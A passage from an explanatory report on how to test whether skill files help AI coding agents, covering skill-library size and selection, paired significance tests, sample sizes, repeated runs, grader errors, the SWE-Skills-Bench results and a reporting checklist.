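Claude lost more than half of its gain before it had to search. The distractors brought the total to only five skills, but they came from a search for skills relevant to the task, so they were probably quite similar to the right ones. Claude loaded all the task's own skills in 49 per cent of runs without distractors and in 31 per cent with them. In the last test with skills, no skill in the collection had been written for the task, so the small gain also reflects how well general skills fit the task.

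Liu, Ji and colleagues also let the agent attempt each task and then rewrite the skills it had found. This raised Claude's success rate from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent when the collection contained the task's own skills, but it didn't help when they were missing, so the extra attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement. Rewriting seems to help agents use relevant skills, but it can't easily supply knowledge that none of the skills contains.

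In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), Liu, Chen and Zhang isolated the effect of library size by keeping each task's skills installed and adding up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. They ran three open models on 82 SkillsBench tasks and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts passed.

| Irrelevant skills | Share of the right skills opened | Runs opening no skill | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
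| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

The models solved an average of 29.2 per cent of tasks without skills, so the gain from skills fell from about 22 points to 9. Measuring only success can miss such a problem. With 100 irrelevant skills, the share of the right skills that GLM-5 opened fell by 25 points, but its success rate fell by only 1 point.

The agents could usually recognise the right skills when they didn't also have to do the task. Asked only to choose from the list of more than 1,000 skills, the same models picked 73.9 per cent of the right ones. The length of the list wasn't the main problem. On ten tasks, replacing the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and locations with placeholders of the same length raised the share of right skills opened from 18.6 to 63.9 per cent. Liu, Chen and Zhang conclude that agents struggle to weigh many meaningful descriptions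 while also starting on the task.

When 1,000 irrelevant skills were installed, having a model first choose up to five skills and showing the agent only those raised the success rate from 38.6 to 51.6 per cent. This matched the rate with no irrelevant skills, and the agent read about three quarters less text. However, the agent can't go back for a skill that the first step left out.

Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, reached a similar conclusion with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Success fell by 21 points when they replaced a library of only helpful skills with one of 202 skills. They attributed 14 points of this loss to changes in which skills the agent opened. The other 7 points were the drop in success among runs that made the same kind of choice. This second part would include any harm from the longer list, but its true value could easily be zero.

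Song and Wei call the larger part "skill shadowing", because one skill can hide another. In a task about counting coins in a video game, for instance, the agent opened a general video skill instead of the right one in all 26 runs. More often, though, agents opened no skill. The share of these runs rose from 12.0 to 38.5 per cent, while the share in which agents opened a wrong skill rose from zero to 8.9 per cent. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern with libraries of 10 to 30 skills.

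The library size at which selection fails varies. In an experiment Li describes, agents chose correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time with 16 to 32 skills and 64 per cent with 256. *SkillCoach* (2026) offers a way to find the limit for a particular agent. The tester adds real distracting skills in steps and looks for the first size at which the F1 score for selection falls by at least 0.10 and doesn't recover at larger sizes. Some tasks should need no skill, so that an agent can't score well by always opening one.

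## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

Many of the differences in the earlier sections amount to only a few tasks. *SkillEvolBench* has 30 tasks for each test role, so a model that loses 10 percentage points has solved only three fewer tasks. Agents' results also vary between identical runs. Before crediting or blaming a skill, a tester has to work out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

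### Counting wins and losses

Both conditions use the same tasks, so the tester can compare them task by task. In *SkillEvolBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 9 of the 30 composition tasks without skills and 6 with the skill library it wrote. The published rates don't show which tasks had different outcomes, but the results might have looked like this.

| | Solved with skills | Failed with skills |
|---|---|---|
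| Solved without skills | 3 | 6 |
| Failed without skills | 3 | 18 |

Here the agent succeeded on 3 tasks only with the skills and on 6 only without them. The other 21 tasks came out the same both ways, so they give no evidence about which condition is better. If the skills made no difference, each of the nine changed tasks would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Nine tosses have 512 possible sequences, of which 130 have three heads or fewer and 130 have three tails or fewer. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 is therefore 260 ÷ 512, or about 0.51. This is the p-value of the exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, and it is well above 0.05, the level below which researchers usually call a difference statistically significant.

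This drop would not have been significant with any other split of wins and losses. Even if the skills had lost three tasks and won none, p would be 0.25. For p to fall below 0.05, at least six tasks have to change, all in the same direction, which is 20 points on a 30-task test. Among the self-written skills in *SkillEvolBench*, the largest change for any one model in any one role is 16.7 points, or five tasks, so none of those individual results could have been significant.

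An interval is more useful than the p-value alone. In the example, the approximate 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −29 to +9 points, so the skills might be seriously harmful or somewhat helpful. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests like this one that can't support a pass or a fail.

### How many tasks a test needs

The number depends on the size of the true change, d, and on the share of tasks where the two conditions disagree, D. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the 0.05 level, a tester needs roughly

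Tasks = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²))² ÷ d²

If results differ between conditions on 30 per cent of tasks and the true change is 10 percentage points, this gives (1.07 + 0.45)² ÷ 0.01, or about 230 tasks. The exact test needs slightly more.

| True change | Tasks needed if 20% disagree | Tasks needed if 30% disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 630 | 940 |
| 10 points | 155 | 230 |
| 20 points | 37 | 56 |

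With 30 tasks, and outcomes that differ between conditions on 30 per cent of them, the exact test would detect a true 10-point change about 9 per cent of the time. Using the same tasks in both conditions already reduces the number needed considerably. With different tasks in each condition, distinguishing a 40 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one would take about 390 tasks per condition.

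Testing whether a skill survives a change is even harder, because the tester has to compare two gains, each with its own error. In the example from the section on fair comparisons, the gain fell from 10 points on the original interface to 3 on the new one. With 30 per cent disagreement and independent errors, detecting that 7-point fall would take more than 900 tasks on each interface. Few tests in this field are nearly that large, so a finding that a skill "kept its gain" often means only that the test was too small to detect a loss.

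Cost is the main obstacle. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs of each scenario. At $5 to $15 a run, testing 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Testing an agent that nearly always succeeds takes fewer runs than testing one that succeeds half the time, because its results vary less.

### Repeating the runs and the learning

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. They set the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) to zero where they could. Outcomes still varied, because small rounding differences in the computation depend on things like how busy the server is. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three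 succeed. Even the newest models averaged only modest scores.

*SkillEvolBench* mentions no repeated runs, confidence intervals or significance tests. Its success rates in each test role are all multiples of one thirtieth, which is consistent with a single run per task. The lack of repeated runs matters most for the no-skill control, because every other condition is compared with it. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 16 of the 30 shortcut tasks without skills, and 11, 13 and 13 with three kinds of self-written skills. If 16 was a lucky result, all three kinds of skill could look harmful even if none was.

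Repeats reduce this noise, but they can't replace new tasks. The variance of the average gain is

(B + W ÷ K) ÷ N

where N is the number of tasks, K is the number of repeats, B is how much the skill's true effect varies between tasks, and W is the noise from one pair of runs to the next. The table uses invented values of B = 0.05 and W = 0.24. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the average gain.

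| Tasks | Repeats | Runs per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.8 points |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 5.7 points |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 4.4 points |

For the same number of runs, testing more tasks works better than repeating each task more often. If new tasks aren't available, the tester should average the repeats for each task before comparing conditions. Counting 30 tasks with five repeats each as 150 separate tasks would make the result look more certain than it is.

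The learning process needs repeating too, because the same method can produce a good skill library in one run and a poor one in the next. Nie and colleagues followed one spreadsheet skill through eight rounds of updates and tested every version three times, but they ran the learning process only once. On spreadsheets with unfamiliar layouts, the success rate peaked at 46.7 per cent after round four and fell to 37.5 per cent by round eight. They think the skill had become too specialised.

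The evidence for that fall is weaker than the 9-point drop suggests. Scores fell on 13 of the 40 tasks, rose on 5 and stayed the same on 22, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. Round four also stands out only because it scored highest of the nine versions, counting the starting skill. The best of nine noisy scores is probably a little lucky, so later scores are likely to be lower even if the skill doesn't get worse.

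### Related tasks and many comparisons

The tests above assume that tasks are independent, but tasks that share a skill tend to succeed or fail together. Each family in *SkillEvolBench* has three test tasks. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the 90 test tasks carry about as much information as 90 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.3) ≈ 56 independent tasks. Tasks in different families may also be dependent, because all 15 test tasks in an environment use the same library and one bad rule could affect any of them. A careful analysis therefore treats each family, or even each environment, as a single unit. With only six environments, p can fall below 0.05 only if all six change in the same direction.

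Testing more models doesn't add tasks either. On the shortcut tasks, revising self-written skills after failures made six models worse and one better, with three unchanged. Treating the models as independent gives a p-value of 0.13. But the models all attempted the same 30 tasks, so a few tasks that happen to suit agents without skills could lower several models' results at once.

Making many comparisons also produces false findings. *SkillEvolBench* compares seven main conditions with no skill, across ten models and three test roles, which makes 210 comparisons. If every skill were useless and each test had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about ten comparisons would look significant. Exact tests on small samples give fewer false alarms than that, but the most striking entries in a large table may still be false alarms.

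The simplest protection against false positives from multiple comparisons is to name one main comparison before running anything. For the others, the Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the results reported as significant.

### What to record besides success

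Two agents can have the same success rate for different reasons. For each run, the tester should record whether the agent opened the skill, whether the skill's code ran, and whether the agent followed the method. These records help explain a result, but the main comparison should still include every run. A low share of failed skill calls, like SkillWeaver's in the tests by Chen and colleagues, doesn't prove that the skill worked.

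The fidelity measure in the previous section covers a skill's most important requirements. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) check every testable instruction in a skill. They rewrite each one in the form "When X happens, the agent shall do Y" and label it as passed, failed or not covered in each run. For the pagination skill, one instruction might be "When a service returns numbered pages, the agent shall continue until a page is empty." A task with a single unnumbered list would leave that instruction uncovered.

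In runs from the SkillsBench leaderboard, the tasks covered only 39 to 46 per cent of the skills' instructions on average, so a skill can do well on the benchmark with more than half of its instructions untested. Knowing which instructions agents break can also help improve a skill. When Tan and colleagues revised skills to emphasise instructions that agents had ignored in failed tasks, 16 per cent of those tasks succeeded within three new attempts. Some failed tasks would pass on a retry anyway, so a figure like this means little without the same number of retries using the original skill.

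Steps, tokens, time and money matter because a skill can greatly increase them without changing whether the agent succeeds. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, collected 182 cases in which an agent passed both with a particular skill and in a comparison run with no skill or a similar skill. In each case, the run with the particular skill used more tokens and more time, and at least one of the two more than doubled. The length of the skill file explained only some of these cases. In 114 of them, the skill led the agent to do unnecessary work, most often excessive checking.

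Dong and colleagues also collected 315 cases in which the run with the skill failed and the comparison run passed. Such pairs can occur by chance. If an agent succeeds half the time whatever skill it has, a quarter of all pairs will look like this. They therefore read the trajectories and discarded cases with weak evidence, probable grading errors or duplicate effects, which left 125. Because they looked specifically for failures, the cases can be used to study how skills can do harm, but not to estimate how often they do.

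Cost figures should include failed runs, since users pay for those too. In *SkillEvolBench*, fixed human-written starter skills added an average of $0.077 per attempted task and lowered success by 2.4 points.

### Choosing a grader

Every success rate also depends on how the grader decides what counts as success.

| Grader | What it examines | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The finished work, on cases the agent can't see | Wrong answer keys, missing cases, rejection of valid alternatives |
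| Process checks | The trajectory and files, for known bad methods or required steps | False matches, missed new shortcuts, rejection of a different sound method |
| Model judge | Anything it can read, against written criteria | Misread evidence, inconsistent verdicts, bias towards one condition |

Hidden tests are usually the best choice for the main result, but the people or models who write them make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was considerably higher on the 26 tasks than on all 50.

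Random grading errors make a skill's effect look smaller. If a grader misjudges 10 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures in both conditions, a true gain of 10 percentage points appears as 8. Errors that favour one condition are worse, because they can create a gain where none exists. Awarding points for a skill's exact command, as the scoring guide used by Shaposhnikov and colleagues did, can create such a false gain.

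Process checks carry the same risk if they give credit for following the skill's own steps. They can still catch an agent that got the right answer in an unacceptable way, so it is best to report them separately from the outcome.

Model judges can assess things that a script can't, such as whether an agent followed an instruction to explain its reasoning. Tan and colleagues compared their judge with human labels before using it widely. The two agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether a run covered an instruction, but only 82 per cent of the time when choosing between passed, failed and not covered. An error rate near one in five is tolerable for finding common problems, but it could easily hide or create a difference of a few points. Evaluators should hide each run's condition from the judge and have people check a sample of runs from each condition.

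### A benchmark where most effects vanish

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering. For each skill, a model that had been told not to give away the skill's methods wrote ten coding tasks set in a real project, then wrote tests for them. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every task once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs. A command loaded the skill at the start of each run that used it, so the agents couldn't overlook it.

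The score for each run is its pass ratio, the share of tests that the agent's work passes. The average pass ratio rose from 76.59 per cent without skills to 76.93 per cent with them. The results were identical in 69 per cent of pairs.

To classify a skill, Han and colleagues take the difference in pass ratio on each of its ten tasks, averaged over the four combinations, and apply a sign-flip test. If the skill had no effect, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Ten differences have 1,024 possible sign patterns, and p is the share of these patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one. A skill with p below 0.05 counts as "Golden" if its average effect is positive and "Harmful" if it is negative. All other skills count as "Ineffective". They classified 4 skills as Golden, 2 as Harmful and 92 as Ineffective.

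The labels depend on consistency as well as size, as these examples show.

| Skill | Average effect | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `viper-configuration` | +17.7 points | Golden |
| `vitest-unit-testing` | +10.1 points | Ineffective |
| `fastapi-patterns` | +3.2 points | Golden |
| `grafana-dashboards` | −3.0 points | Harmful |
| `zustand-state-management` | −7.7 points | Ineffective |
| `asyncio-patterns` | −17.0 points | Harmful |

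This rule can't reliably detect small effects. With ten tasks, a skill has an 80 per cent chance of producing a significant result only if its average effect is about as large as the standard deviation of the ten differences. If that standard deviation is 15 points, the skill has to change the average score by about 15 points. Han and colleagues point out that "Ineffective" means they detected no consistent effect, not that the effect is zero.

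The average effect over all 98 skills is much more precise than the estimates for individual skills, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.4 to +1.1 points based on the spread of the individual effects. The benchmark is good evidence that public skills like these add very little on average to similar tasks, but many individual skills could still help or harm by several points.

Some of the six labelled skills may be false alarms. With 98 tests at the 0.05 level, chance could produce up to about five labels, and Han and colleagues describe no correction for this. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.0005. The smallest p-value that ten tasks can produce is 2 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.002, so no skill could have met that threshold, however large its effect.

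The two largest effects are more convincing than the other four, because each is more than 10 points in the same direction in all four combinations. The gain from `viper-configuration` also has a clear cause. The skill teaches agents to use Viper, a library for reading a program's settings, and agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill and in 20 of the 40 without it. But the tasks were built around Viper's features, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may favour particular implementations.

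Han and colleagues also conclude that a skill's usefulness depends on the model and harness. With the same model, 40 of the 98 skills changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, between Codex and Claude Code. But about half would change sign even if every skill were useless and the measured effects were pure noise. Noise could also explain the weak correlations between model-harness combinations, which range from −0.11 to 0.21. Repeating the runs within each combination, as they plan to do, would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

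### A reporting checklist

A report on any of these tests should:

1. Name the main comparison and the smallest change that would matter, both chosen before the runs began.
2. Describe the model, harness, dates and limits, and state exactly what differed between conditions.
3. Count tasks, task families, learned libraries and repeats separately.
4. Give success with and without the skill, and the skill gain, in both the original and the changed setting.
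5. Give the wins, losses and ties, a 95 per cent interval and a paired p-value, and publish the result for each task.
6. Explain how the analysis handled related tasks.
7. List every model, variant and measure tested, including those that showed nothing, and any correction for multiple comparisons.
8. Say how often the agent opened the skill, ran it and followed it.
9. Give steps, tokens, time and cost for all runs, including failures.
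10. Describe the grader and its error rate on a sample that people checked from each condition.
11. Call the result inconclusive if the interval includes both no effect and a change large enough to matter.
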